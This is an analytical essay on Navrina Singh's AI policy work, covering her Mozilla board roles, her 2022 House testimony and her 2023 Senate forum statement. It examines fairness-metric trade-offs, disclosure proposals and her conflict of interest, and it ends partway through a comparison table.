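# Navrina Singh's public policy work: congressional testimony, the Senate AI Insight Forum, and board and advisory roles

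## Singh's background and the Mozilla Foundation board, from 2020

Navrina Singh trained as an engineer and is the chief executive of Credo AI, a US company she founded in 2020 that sells software for governing AI systems. Since that year she has also advised or addressed legislators, non-profits and international bodies on how AI should be governed. She joined the board of the Mozilla Foundation in 2020, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in 2022 and took part in a Senate forum on AI in 2023. She has also served on the National AI Advisory Committee, a US federal advisory body, and her other roles involve the OECD, the United Nations and the World Economic Forum.

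### From Qualcomm to Credo AI

Singh grew up in India and moved to the United States to study, with help from her parents and a scholarship. She earned a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to Kumar (2026), in *Navrina Singh wins Wisconsin Alumni Association's 2026 Luminary Award*. She then spent twelve years at the mobile phone chipmaker Qualcomm, starting in engineering and also working in strategy and product management. In her last job there, she ran ImpaQt, the company's technology incubator, and worked with startups in machine intelligence. She next worked at Microsoft as director of product development for AI, according to Mozilla (2020), in *Navrina Singh Joins the Mozilla Foundation Board of Directors*. Kumar traces Credo AI to questions Singh began asking at Microsoft about what responsible AI looks like and who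 is accountable for it.

In June 2020, Mozilla and Singh both described her as a "co-founder" of Credo AI, while Kumar calls her its "founder". Mozilla also described Credo AI as an AI Fund company, which means it came out of the venture studio started by the AI researcher Andrew Ng.

Mozilla described the new company's business as auditing and governing machine learning. By 2026, according to Kumar, Credo AI was selling organisations a platform to govern, measure and monitor all their AI systems in one place and keep up with new regulations and standards.

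Those customers are buying help with AI governance, which is the rules, checks and records an organisation uses to decide how its AI systems are built, bought and used. A bank that wants a model to screen loan applications, for example, has to decide who may approve the model, which tests it must pass first, what to record about the results, and who reviews the model if it starts turning down people it used to accept, and very little of this is computer science. Singh calls the goal Responsible AI, by which she means AI that performs well and is fair, transparent, safe, secure, privacy-preserving and auditable. These properties can conflict. The bank may need data on ethnicity to check whether the loan model treats ethnic groups alike, while a privacy officer would prefer that the bank never collect it. Governance includes settling such conflicts and recording how.

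Credo AI helps other companies document their AI systems, so it sees where documents are missing and which rules people find impossible to follow. It also gains customers whenever a government makes testing or disclosure compulsory. So when Singh asks for such rules, she knows the subject and stands to profit from them. Neither fact settles whether she is right. A fairer test is whether her argument would still be persuasive from someone with nothing to sell, and whether she gives any weight to remedies that would bring Credo AI no work.

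In the United States, the usual reference point for AI governance is the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, published it in January 2023 on instructions from Congress. It divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies and make particular people responsible for them.
- **Map:** work out what a system is for and whom it could affect.
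- **Measure:** test for the risks that the mapping turned up.
- **Manage:** decide what to do about those risks, in order of priority, and keep watching.

The framework is voluntary. NIST does not issue certificates or fine companies for ignoring it, and they may adopt as much of it as they like. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Some states have written the voluntary guidance into law. Under a Texas law that took effect on 1 January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's companion guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

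### The appointment of June 2020

Singh joined the Mozilla Foundation's board two and a half years before the NIST framework was released. The foundation is a California non-profit that owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. According to the foundation's *Sisi ni nani*, the Swahili version of its "who we are" page, the board governs the foundation, and the Mozilla Manifesto, a statement of principles about the internet, guides it.

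The Mozilla Foundation mainly campaigns and makes grants. It reported spending about $17.1 million on programmes in 2021, according to its tax return for that year, *Form 990* (2022). About $11.1 million went to fellowships, awards and other support for people working on the health of the internet, $5.2 million to public campaigns, and $0.8 million to research and publications. In one of the campaigns, thousands of YouTube users helped to research the site's recommendation algorithm. About two thirds of the foundation's revenue that year came from licensing royalties, so it depends much less on donations than most campaigning charities do.

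The directors oversee this work but leave its management to the staff. According to Mozilla's *Board* page, they meet four times a year, in a loose cycle that starts with the budget and moves on to programmes, strategy and a year-end review. Some also sit on committees or help senior staff with special projects. In its 2021 return, the foundation reported that Singh spent an average of one hour a week on the role. It gave the same figure for every other outside director, so this is probably a convention more than a measurement. Mitchell Baker, who chaired the board, wanted directors to be closer to the organisation than is usual. In *Expanding Mozilla's Boards in 2023*, Baker (2023) invited them to build relationships with managers, employees and volunteers, and acknowledged that such contacts are usually seen as a nuisance to executives.

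Baker announced Singh's appointment on 22 June 2020. The search had begun in January and drew more than 100 recommendations and self-nominations. Mozilla cut these to a shortlist by desk review, then held longer conversations. It wanted a more diverse board and expertise that its programmes needed, "particularly in artificial intelligence". Singh's years at Microsoft and Qualcomm had given her that expertise. Baker also wanted more global representation. Singh lived in the United States, as Baker acknowledged, but had built working relationships in China, India and Japan.

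Singh and Mozilla already knew each other. She had come across Mozilla's work through the Marketplace for Ethical and Responsible AI Tools, a non-profit initiative she had worked on about building, testing and deploying AI responsibly. Her work on it is some evidence that her interest in the subject was more than a sales pitch for Credo AI. The evidence is not very strong, because a marketplace for responsible AI tools is close to what the company went on to sell.

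Singh gave her own reasons the same day in a post, *Why I'm Joining the Mozilla Board* (Mozilla, 2020). She had used Firefox for 15 years, and her attachment deepened when Mozilla added an addendum to its manifesto in March 2018, for the manifesto's twentieth anniversary. The original manifesto dealt mostly with keeping the internet open, secure and under its users' control, while the addendum is about people. In it, Mozilla committed itself to an internet where demographic characteristics do not decide anyone's access or opportunities, and where civil discourse, human dignity and individual expression can flourish. It also promised to promote critical thinking, verifiable facts and collaboration among diverse communities. The promise of equal access mattered most to Singh, who had grown up in India in the 1990s with few routes to opportunities abroad. She read the addendum as a commitment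 that Mozilla could act on. Her list of what technology should bring to humanity, near the end of the post, follows the addendum almost phrase by phrase.

Her main, narrower purpose in joining was to support Mozilla's leaders in their work on "trustworthy AI", Mozilla's term for AI that is transparent, accountable and respectful of its users. She praised Mozilla for having always rejected black-box systems, whose inner workings outsiders cannot see, and asked how people could build technology that is "demonstrably worthy of trust". Demonstrating that a system is trustworthy, in addition to making it so, takes tests and records that somebody else can check, and Credo AI exists to meet that need.

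Singh's board seat overlapped with her company's work, so it was not a disinterested credential. Mozilla was trying to raise public awareness of, and demand for, responsible AI, especially in consumer products, while Credo AI was selling organisations the means to meet such demand. The overlap was public. Baker opened the announcement with Singh's role at the company and cited her experience as a reason to appoint her.

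### Committee work, Mozilla.ai and departure

The board's responsibilities grew while Singh was a member. In 2019 the foundation's directors concentrated on its charitable programmes and lightly oversaw one subsidiary. By 2022 they were overseeing four: the Mozilla Corporation, an investment fund called Mozilla Ventures, a new AI company called Mozilla.ai, and the company behind the Thunderbird email program. These details come from slides that the Mozilla Foundation (2023) prepared for a board meeting on 27 January 2023.

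In those slides, Singh is listed on the audit committee, the committee overseeing the foundation's programmes, and the board of Mozilla.ai, as well as the main board. The programme committee is the closest documented link between Singh and the "trustworthy AI" campaign, because by then the foundation had directed both its grant-making and its public advocacy at that goal. Management told the directors that the committee arrangement "isn't working yet" and proposed merging the programme, finance and diversity committees into a single programme board, with Singh as a member.

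The circulating copies of these slides are on a third-party website, which is a reason for some caution. Mozilla has posted public copies of its board presentations since September 2020, and the slides' title and month match an entry in its own list. The evidence for Singh's seat on the Mozilla.ai board is stronger. On 22 March 2023, Mozilla announced a $30 million investment in the company and named Singh to its initial three-member board, with Karim Lakhani of Harvard and Mark Surman, the foundation's president (*Introducing Mozilla.ai*, Mozilla, 2023). Mozilla.ai was to build open-source AI outside the big technology companies, beginning with tools to make generative AI safer and more transparent, and with recommendation systems that do not misinform people or harm their well-being.

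Biographies that credit Singh with supporting Mozilla's trustworthy AI work, or with a seat on the Mozilla.ai board, have a basis in Mozilla's own records. Those records document the positions she held but do not tie any particular campaign, grant or decision to her. As one of seven or eight directors, she could have shaped the AI work a great deal or hardly at all. The decision to publish board slides came three months after she joined, but only the timing connects it to her praise of Mozilla's openness.

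Singh left the foundation's board in May 2023, after almost three years. The date comes from the foundation's tax filings, as extracted on ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation* page, which marks Singh's entry "End 05/23" and gives the same end date for another director, Wambui Kinya. A second set of board slides, dated 5 October 2023 and available from the same third-party site, is consistent with that date. In it, the Mozilla Foundation (2023) recorded that Singh and Kinya had given notice in February that they would not stand for re-election. Mozilla now lists both as former board members.

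Singh gave no public reason for leaving the foundation's board. Mozilla cited an increased workload when it explained why it wanted a larger board, but it had decided in January, before Singh gave notice, to recruit up to three more directors. She was not breaking with Mozilla, which named her to the Mozilla.ai board a month after she had said she would leave the foundation's. It is unclear how long she kept the Mozilla.ai seat, so a biography that lists it in the present tense needs a more recent source than the launch announcement. In late 2023 the foundation appointed four new directors, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Mozilla, 2023, *Mozilla Foundation Welcomes Four New Board Members*).

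Money was probably not much of a motive for serving. The foundation paid Singh nothing in 2020 or 2021, $12,500 in 2022 and $37,083 in 2023, according to the filings. Mozilla's *Building a team to fix the internet* gives the standard fee as $25,000 a year plus a small amount for committee work. Singh served for five months in 2023 but received more than a full year's fee, which suggests that part of the payment was for earlier service. Directors of the Mozilla Corporation, by comparison, received $200,000 a year.

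Singh was still a Mozilla director in September 2022, when she first put her case for AI rules to Congress.

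## The September 2022 testimony to a House subcommittee

On 29 September 2022, the research and technology subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a hearing on "Trustworthy AI: Managing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence". Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, chaired it, and Randy Feenstra of Iowa was the senior Republican. *Trustworthy AI* (2022), the committee's briefing paper, raised questions about what harm AI systems can do, what universities, companies and government were doing about it, and where the government should concentrate its efforts. The hearing took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and much of the discussion was about systems that sort people or images, such as those used for credit scoring and cancer screening.

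Singh spoke last of the four witnesses. The others were Elham Tabassi, who led the work on trustworthy AI at NIST, which was about to finish its voluntary risk framework; Charles Isbell, a machine-learning researcher and dean of computing at Georgia Tech; and Jordan Crenshaw, the vice president in charge of technology policy at the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. A footnote in the briefing paper had named Credo AI as an example of a company with its own tools for finding and reducing AI risks. The sentence before that footnote credited the Mozilla Foundation, on whose board Singh sat, with funding open-source tools for auditing AI. Stevens introduced Singh by her company, her time at Microsoft and her seat on the National AI Advisory Committee, but did not mention Mozilla, according to the official transcript, the House Science Committee's *Trustworthy AI* (2023).

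One of Singh's three points was that companies should govern an AI system over its whole life. A loan model can pass every test at launch and still go wrong a year later, if the lender starts attracting a different kind of customer. In *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh* (2022), Singh therefore asked for continuous evaluation, from design and development through testing to everyday use.

She also argued that the measures must fit the context, because a good result for one use of AI may be a bad one for another. This view favors her company's business, which is helping each customer choose its measures, but Tabassi, who had nothing to sell, shared it. In *Trustworthy AI*, Tabassi (2022) called context a significant challenge in evaluating AI, since accuracy alone cannot show whether a system should be deployed. The same error rate might be tolerable in a film recommender but not in a medical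 device.

Finally, she said that government should require transparency reporting, meaning regular published disclosure of how an AI system behaves, what risks it carries and how its owner governs it. This was the most contentious of her three points because the reporting would be mandatory.

### Disclosure before standards

A legislator might expect to set a standard first and then make companies report whether they meet it. Singh wanted the reports first. She thought companies were stuck in a circle, which runs roughly like this:

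1. New regulations demand that AI be "fair" or "transparent", but there is no agreed standard for either.
2. Each company has to invent its own measures and justify them.
3. When the results come in, the company cannot tell whether they are good. A lender might find that its model is four percentage points less accurate for women than for men, and have no idea whether its competitors' gap is one point or ten.
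4. Publishing the figure might embarrass the company, so it keeps the figure private.
5. Its competitors reason the same way, so nobody learns what is normal or achievable, and no benchmark forms.

If the law required every company to report, none would stand out merely for publishing its results. Policymakers could then compare those results and set a benchmark based on what the better companies achieve. Singh called reporting "the step that gets us to standards that can be enforced".

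The evidence for this came from Credo AI's customers. Singh told Feenstra that they saw the value of transparency reports but did not share them widely because they did not know how their competitors would compare. That is plausible, but companies have another reason not to share them. Crenshaw (2022), in *Testimony of Jordan Crenshaw*, described companies as very risk-averse about legal liability. A lender that publishes a gap between men and women gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, and learning its competitors' figures would not remove that fear. If liability is the main reason companies don't share reports, a mandate would still produce them, but companies might test no more than the law required, to avoid finding anything awkward.

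The sequence also has a gap. Reports can produce a benchmark only if companies measure the same things. If one lender publishes approval rates and another publishes error rates, nobody can tell which is doing better. Somebody would have to choose at least a few common measures before the first reports came in, though the pass mark could be set later.

Crenshaw's written testimony contains a possible counterexample to the claim that companies will not publish unless they have to. More than two dozen developers of self-driving vehicles had given voluntary safety self-assessments to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety, even though there was no settled benchmark. Crenshaw said that these documents gave the public valuable information, but did not say whether they could be used to compare one developer with another. Singh's argument depends on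 that kind of comparison.

Isbell favoured transparency but was more open than Singh about its drawbacks. He wrote that researchers had shown that a more transparent AI system is easier to hack and, if it is a trade secret, easier to copy. This is a stronger objection to opening up a model's inner workings than to publishing its error rates, which reveal much less. Isbell was closer to Singh than to Crenshaw on whether to compel companies to act. He told the subcommittee that little of the research on securing AI had reached systems in use, probably because companies lacked the incentive, and that companies respond to requirements from the market or from policy.

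Singh dismissed the idea that regulation would drive companies abroad or make AI stagnate. She again relied on the companies she worked with, which repeatedly told her they wanted compliant and fair systems. But companies that pay for help with governance are not representative of American business. She conceded that small firms could not implement new standards as fast as multinationals, and asked standard-setters to allow for that.

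### Loans, cancer scans and two kinds of parity

To show why measures must fit the context, Singh described two main ways to check an AI system for bias. **Parity of performance** means the system is equally accurate for every group of people. **Parity of outcomes** means it gives a benefit to every group at the same rate.

She applied parity of outcomes to loans. On this view, a credit model is unfair if it finds Black women creditworthy at a much lower rate than white men. For a system that looks for cancer in scans, she wanted parity of performance, meaning that the system should be equally accurate for women and men, even if it finds breast cancer much more often in women. Women get breast cancer more often, so a system that reported it at equal rates would be wrong about many people.

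Loans are harder, because a lender is also trying to predict something that may differ between groups. Take an invented example. Two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 40 would. A system that predicts perfectly approves 60 and 40. It has parity of performance, since it is never wrong about anyone, but not parity of outcomes. Now suppose that the lender insists on approving 50 from each group, and chooses them as accurately as possible:

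| Approving 50 from each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 50 | 40 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 0 |
| Would default, approved | 0 | 10 |
| Would default, refused | 40 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Both groups now get loans at the same rate, and the system is equally accurate for both, so it passes both of Singh's tests. But its only mistakes are refusing ten people in group A who would have repaid their loans and approving ten in group B who will default. Those defaults cost the lender money, and the loans may not help the borrowers either. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference between the groups because it counts both kinds of mistake alike.

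Singh knew that accuracy can hide such things. She wrote that each parity covers many possible measures, and that the right one depends on which mistake is worse. In cancer detection, the worse mistake is telling a sick person that they are healthy, so assessors might compare how often that happens in each group. For a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face, it is letting in a stranger.

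The 10% error in each group is not the result of a badly designed system. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a system approves two groups at the same rate, their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A base rate here is the share of a group that would repay. The reasoning is short. If the lender approves *q* people from each group, with *q* somewhere between 40 and 60, it must wrongly refuse at least 60 − *q* people in group A and wrongly approve at least *q* − 40 in group B:

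$$(60 - q) + (q - 40) = 20$$

The *q* cancels out, so the lender makes at least 20 mistakes whatever number it picks. If it approves 60 from each group, all 20 are wrong approvals in group B, and if it approves 40, all 20 are wrong refusals in group A.

Could the lender at least give both groups the same mix of mistakes? It could, but only by making the system useless. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, showed that equal approval rates and equal rates of both kinds of error can coexist only if the base rates are equal or the system chooses at random. In the invented example, let *t* be the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves and *f* the share of bad ones, with both the same in each group. Equal approvals then require

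$$60t + 40f = 40t + 60f$$

which is true only if *t* = *f*. The lender would have to approve people who will default as readily as people who will repay, and it could do that by drawing lots. Bargh and colleagues work through a mortgage case of their own, in which a third of established workers and a tenth of young ones repay on time. The system that treats both groups alike on all these measures selects 30% of each, and turns away 70% of the people who would have repaid.

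The classic impossibility result is about a different pair of goals, calibration and equal accuracy. A score is calibrated if it means the same thing in every group, so that about 80% of the people rated 80% likely to repay do repay, whichever group they belong to. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a calibrated system cannot also be equally accurate across two groups for both good and bad borrowers, unless its predictions are perfect or the groups' base rates are equal. According to *The Pokémon Theorem*, a 2026 paper on fairness criteria, earlier researchers had found that any two of equal outcomes, equal error rates and calibration conflict.

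These theorems support Singh's claim that no single definition of fairness suits every use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) matches measures to uses much as she did: equal rates of missed cases for a screening test, equal rates of false alarms for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a score that a doctor has to interpret. It also reports a simulation with unequal base rates, in which equalising the error rates cut overall accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9% and the share of "high-risk" labels that were correct in one group from 68.5% to 53.9%.

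But Singh made the choice of measure sound more technical than it is. In the loan example, that choice determines who loses out, and no data scientist can settle that by studying the model. She recommended consulting the organisation that builds a system about what counts as acceptable performance. That organisation knows the system best, but it also has an interest in the answer.

The theorems also bear on her disclosure rule. The lender in the example could truthfully report that its system is 90% accurate for both groups without revealing which group its mistakes hurt. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) contains a similar warning about research that reports only one measure of fairness. A useful rule would require lenders to report approval rates and both kinds of error for each group.

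Even that is harder than it sounds. Anyone with the lender's records can count approvals, but a lender rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The records may also measure the wrong thing. Isbell gave the example of risk scores that courts use to predict whether someone will commit another crime. The scores actually predict whether that person will be arrested and convicted again, which is more likely in a heavily policed area.

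### Questions from the members

Jake LaTurner, a Kansas Republican, identified the main tension in the testimony. He said Singh wanted policymakers to set benchmarks for fairness but also believed that no single set of measures could fit every context, and he asked how Congress could then regulate. Singh cited NIST's work with industry as a model for context-specific standards and said that transparency reporting would help with benchmarking. When LaTurner asked what Congress and its industry partners could do better, she suggested starting with the application and the people it affects, then setting measures and reporting requirements to suit.

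This is a partial answer. One can consistently want common standards within each use of AI and different standards between uses. The four-fifths rule in US employment discrimination law already works this way. Under the rule, selecting people from a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-favoured group counts as evidence of adverse impact. Tabassi's written testimony described a NIST project that was starting with bias in credit decisions and might later cover hiring and school admissions. Singh could have cited either the rule or the project as an example.

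Singh did not tell LaTurner who would choose the measure when people disagree, or how the pass mark would be set. If every lender published its approval rates, Congress would know how large the gaps were, but not how large they should be. The four-fifths rule does set a pass mark, but the invented lender's perfect system would fail it, because 40 approvals are only two thirds of 60. To pass while still approving everyone in group A who would repay, the lender would have to approve 48 people in group B, eight of whom would default. Somebody would have to decide whether those defaults are worth accepting, which they may be, particularly if past discrimination helps to explain why the base rates differ.

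Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a physicist, asked whether the whole discussion was converging. It seemed to him that AI behaviour was growing more complex much faster than anyone could categorise and regulate it. He said a credit-scoring model that works on fixed data has a large but finite range of behaviour, whereas a system that learns from other intelligent agents has a vastly larger one. Isbell answered no, because the problems grow exponentially and the solutions only linearly, but said progress was still possible. Singh thought the field was moving towards convergence, and cited NIST and discussions around the world about context, measures and reporting.

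Isbell and Singh were partly answering different questions. Isbell was talking about whether people can understand what AI systems do, and Singh about whether people are coming to agree on how to assess them. Both could be right, but Isbell's answer was the better reply to Foster. Singh's examples, the loan and the scan, involve systems that give one answer about one person, and each answer is right or wrong. It is much less clear what parity of performance would mean for a system that keeps changing its behaviour in response to others.

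Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, raised facial recognition on police body cameras, which he said misidentified people of colour, and especially women of colour, much more often than others. Singh replied that Credo AI worked on facial recognition, among other applications, and that irresponsible AI does most harm to historically excluded groups. She did not say whether the police should use the technology, or how accurate it would have to be first. Her written testimony would have given her a better answer, since its example of parity of performance is whether a system detects Black women's faces as accurately as white men's. NIST was also already evaluating face recognition, as Tabassi's testimony noted, so companies in this field did not have to work out every measure on their own.

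Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, worried that AI would take over more decisions and push people "into irrelevance". Singh talked about economic change, education and retraining. McNerney summed this up as teaching people to use AI productively so that it does not make decisions for them, and she agreed. Retraining helps people whose jobs change, but it does little for a loan applicant who wants a person to reconsider the case. Choosing which decisions need a person's approval is a basic part of AI governance, so it is surprising that Singh did not bring it up.

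McNerney also asked Crenshaw whether the Chamber would support a US law regulating AI. Crenshaw thought it "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and wanted NIST to finish its voluntary framework first, though the Chamber did want a national privacy law. He thought voluntary guidance could still have force, because agencies can act against a company that publicly claims to follow a guideline but doesn't. Later, Beyer asked Tabassi whether it was naive to think the rules could stay voluntary indefinitely. She replied that NIST is not a regulator.

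Crenshaw and Singh both praised NIST's framework and wanted different rules for different sectors, but they differed over whether government should compel companies to do anything yet. Nobody at the hearing asked Crenshaw about requiring companies only to publish results, which is much less prescriptive than regulating how a system must behave. In writing, Crenshaw objected to agencies regulating technology prescriptively "without first establishing a strong public record". Compulsory reports on how AI systems perform would be one way to build that record.

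## The Senate AI Insight Forum of November 2023 and what followed

Fourteen months after the House hearing, Singh put a longer list of requests to the Senate. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had decided that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. He and three other senators, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. More than 150 experts took part, according to the policy roadmap the four published in May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Singh joined the seventh forum, on transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright, on 29 November 2023.

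### Behind closed doors

The House hearing was public. Members questioned the witnesses, and the committee published a transcript that shows how Singh answered LaTurner. The Senate forums were closed to the press, and the four hosts moderated them. About two thirds of the Senate attended the first one, where the guests included Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but the senators in the audience could not ask questions. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reported that Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called closed sessions for "tech giants" a terrible precedent. The hosts wanted an "unvarnished discussion". Miller found that people could speak more freely than at a hearing, and that this helped the head of Clearview AI, a controversial facial recognition company, take up a notable share of the fourth forum.

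Nineteen people took part in the seventh forum, among them a musician, several union leaders, and executives from Spotify and Sony Music. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) planned three hours, or less than ten minutes per participant including the senators' questions. The first half was to cover copyright and intellectual property, and the second transparency and explainability. In *Senator Schumer AI Insight Forum*, a post for Credo AI, Gamboa and Fuelle (2023) welcomed the chance for startups to be heard alongside "the big players".

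Outsiders know the discussion mainly from what participants told reporters. Miller lists AI assurance sandboxes, one of Singh's proposals, among the subjects discussed, but does not say who raised them. Singh's five-page written statement is therefore the best evidence of what she wanted, and outsiders cannot tell whether a senator pressed her on it.

### What Singh asked for

Singh's House testimony had mostly concerned companies reporting on their own systems. Generative AI complicated this because companies often build on models made by others. In *Written Statement of Navrina Singh* (2023), Singh asked for disclosure along the whole AI value chain, made up of the model developer, the infrastructure provider, the application builder and the user.

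Suppose a bank buys a chatbot that advises customers on mortgages, which a software firm built on OpenAI's GPT-4. If the chatbot gives worse advice in Spanish, the cause might be the model's training data, the firm's instructions to the model, or the bank's failure to test it in Spanish. Singh wanted companies like these to produce governance artifacts, documents that record facts about an AI system. OpenAI might supply a model card, describing the model and its test results, and a similar card for the data. The software firm would add a report on the risks of using the model for mortgage advice. The bank could then see what the others had tested and what it still had to test itself.

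The bank would still have a lot to test, because it cannot learn from a model card how the model will behave in a product that OpenAI has never seen. Singh makes the same point about context.

For the finished product, she proposed an algorithmic impact assessment, a pre-deployment study of the system's performance, fairness and likely harms. She compared this to environmental and privacy assessments and called it a "litmus test". But Singh did not specify what should happen to a system that does badly, such as whether the company would have to fix it or could release it with a warning. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who also took part, was more definite. She told Miller that the law should forbid black-box models in high-stakes uses unless nobody can create an equally accurate model that people can understand. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, since a company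 could claim to have looked for an understandable model without finding one. Still, the rule could stop a bad deployment, whereas disclosure does so only if somebody acts on it.

Singh also wanted Congress to make companies report the percentage of their investment that goes to AI safety and governance. She did not specify which total the percentage should be based on. If one company spends $5 million of a $50 million AI budget on safety and another spends $100 million of $10 billion, the first reports 10% and the second 1%, though the second spends twenty times as much. Either could have the safer products. Companies could also raise the figure by relabelling ordinary work, since a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers is both a safety measure and basic product development. Buying Credo AI's software would raise it too. The figure might help identify a company that cuts its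 safety budget from one year to the next, but it is a weak measure of safety.

Her request for a federal taxonomy of AI risks was more modest. She wanted more money for the Commerce Department so that two of its agencies, NIST and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, could expand their work on a shared list of risks. That would partly provide the common measures missing from her 2022 argument, although two companies could still measure the same risk in different ways.

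The biggest change since 2022 was her call for an independent federal agency or a Cabinet-level post with authority to regulate AI, including foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. At the House hearing, she had relied on NIST, which cannot compel companies to do anything. She also supported giving existing agencies more staff and expertise but doubted that scattered agencies could keep up with generative AI.

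The new body would also oversee investment in research and coordinate a national AI strategy. This combination is risky because an agency responsible for America's success in AI has a reason to be lenient with the companies that deliver it. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

Copyright took up much of the forum but appears in Singh's statement only in the title. This was a missed opportunity, because her proposed data set cards bear directly on it. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, complained to Miller that AI companies had scraped news sites on a huge scale and that nobody knew the full extent because the companies did not disclose their training material. Data set cards that listed sources would help show how much was scraped. If Singh had made this argument, she would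 have had to address the worry Schumer raised in his opening remarks that forcing companies to reveal too much of their intellectual property would harm innovation and help America's adversaries.

### Sandboxes and the people harmed

An AI assurance sandbox is a supervised setting where a company can temporarily test its compliance without risking penalties. As Singh described it, the company would test its safeguards and disclosures, get direct feedback from regulators, and have a "grace period" to adapt to new rules. She called the sandbox a "safe harbor" and thought early missteps were inevitable.

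The sandbox is her best answer to the worry that companies will test as little as they can if they must publish the results. In a sandbox, a company can look for faults without being punished for finding them.

Whether this weakens accountability depends on who bears the losses from mistakes. Imagine a lender whose new model wrongly refuses 200 people during six months in a sandbox. If the lender was running the model on old applications, nobody lost anything and a fine would achieve little. If the refusals were real, 200 people went without loans. The regulator might still reasonably waive the fine, provided that the lender reports and fixes the fault and the 200 people can claim compensation. If the safe harbour also blocks their claims, they bear the losses from mistakes that the lender learns from.

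Singh's promise of relief from "financial repercussions" for companies would fit either version. She did not propose a time limit or conditions of entry. She also did not say whether the public would learn what the regulator learned inside the sandbox, an odd omission from a statement about transparency.

Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, paid much more attention to people like the 200. *Making AI more explainable to protect the public* (Turner Lee, 2023) described how Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was pregnant, in front of her family after facial recognition software wrongly linked her to a crime. Woodruff had to post a $100,000 bond to get out of jail. An impact assessment might have warned the police about the software's errors, but nothing in Singh's statement would have helped Woodruff afterwards. Turner Lee wanted a private right of action,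 a law that lets people sue when AI harms them. She also asked for plain disclosures to consumers and a formal commission to work out further rules, and suggested rating AI systems the way the Energy Star label rates appliances.

Singh's proposals and Turner Lee's would work better together. As Turner Lee pointed out, people have no reasonable way to find out that an AI system has treated them differently from others in a similar position. A rejected loan applicant sees only their own rejection. Published error rates would give that applicant some evidence, and the threat of a lawsuit would give the lender a reason to act on its own reports. But a right to sue also makes companies more afraid of what they might find. One compromise would be for the sandbox to suspend the regulator's fines but not victims' claims. A company would still have some reason to avoid looking for faults, but less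 than without a sandbox.

### The conflict of interest

After asking Congress to consider compulsory disclosure, Singh recommended Credo AI's new AI Trust Reports, which describe a system's risks, controls and compliance, as one way to provide transparency along the value chain. She added that they help startups to "enhance their marketability". One objection is that Singh was asking Congress to make companies buy a product that her own company sells.

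Money seems to have influenced opinion at the forums. After the eighth forum, on catastrophic risks, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Miller that the participants who put the probability of doom at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Singh had a different incentive, because a company that sells AI governance gains if lawmakers worry more about AI, while one that sells AI generally gains if they worry less. Although hearing from both is no reason to trust either, it may give senators a more balanced picture.

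A better defence is that people with nothing to sell asked for much the same things. Damon Hewitt, who runs the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, argued at the fifth forum for testing AI tools before and after deployment, on the model of environmental impact assessments. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the fourth forum that compulsory transparency about how well AI products work might weed out "snake oil". Singh also disclosed her interest by describing Credo AI's business at the start of her statement. Some of her requests could even reduce the company's work. For example, she wanted clear standards to take the guesswork out of compliance, but customers pay Credo AI partly to deal with that guesswork.

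This defence is convincing for disclosure and impact assessments. It is weaker for the spending figure, which rewards a company for buying governance tools whether or not they make anyone safer. It also does not explain why Singh proposed neither a right to sue nor a ban on certain uses of AI. Either would bring Credo AI much less work than a reporting rule. Self-interest may not be the reason she left them out, as the forum's subject was transparency. But senators still needed people like Rudin and Turner Lee to complete the list of remedies.

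### From the 2024 roadmap to the bills of 2026

Schumer told reporters after the seventh forum that legislation was "months, not days, not years" away. What the four senators published the following May was mostly a list of things for committees to consider:

| Singh's proposal, 2023 | The senators' roadmap, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Disclosure along the value chain | Consider a law on public transparency, with special rules for some uses; consider whether developers should disclose training data |
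| Impact assessments before deployment | Work out when to require evaluation of a model before deployment |
| Reporting the share of investment spent on safety and governance | No equivalent |
| Federal taxonomy of risks | Consider a risk regime based on capabilities; fund NIST's work on AI |
| Sandboxes with a grace period | Support sandboxes as one method of testing; no mention of a grace period |
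| A new agency or Cabinet-level post | No equivalent |

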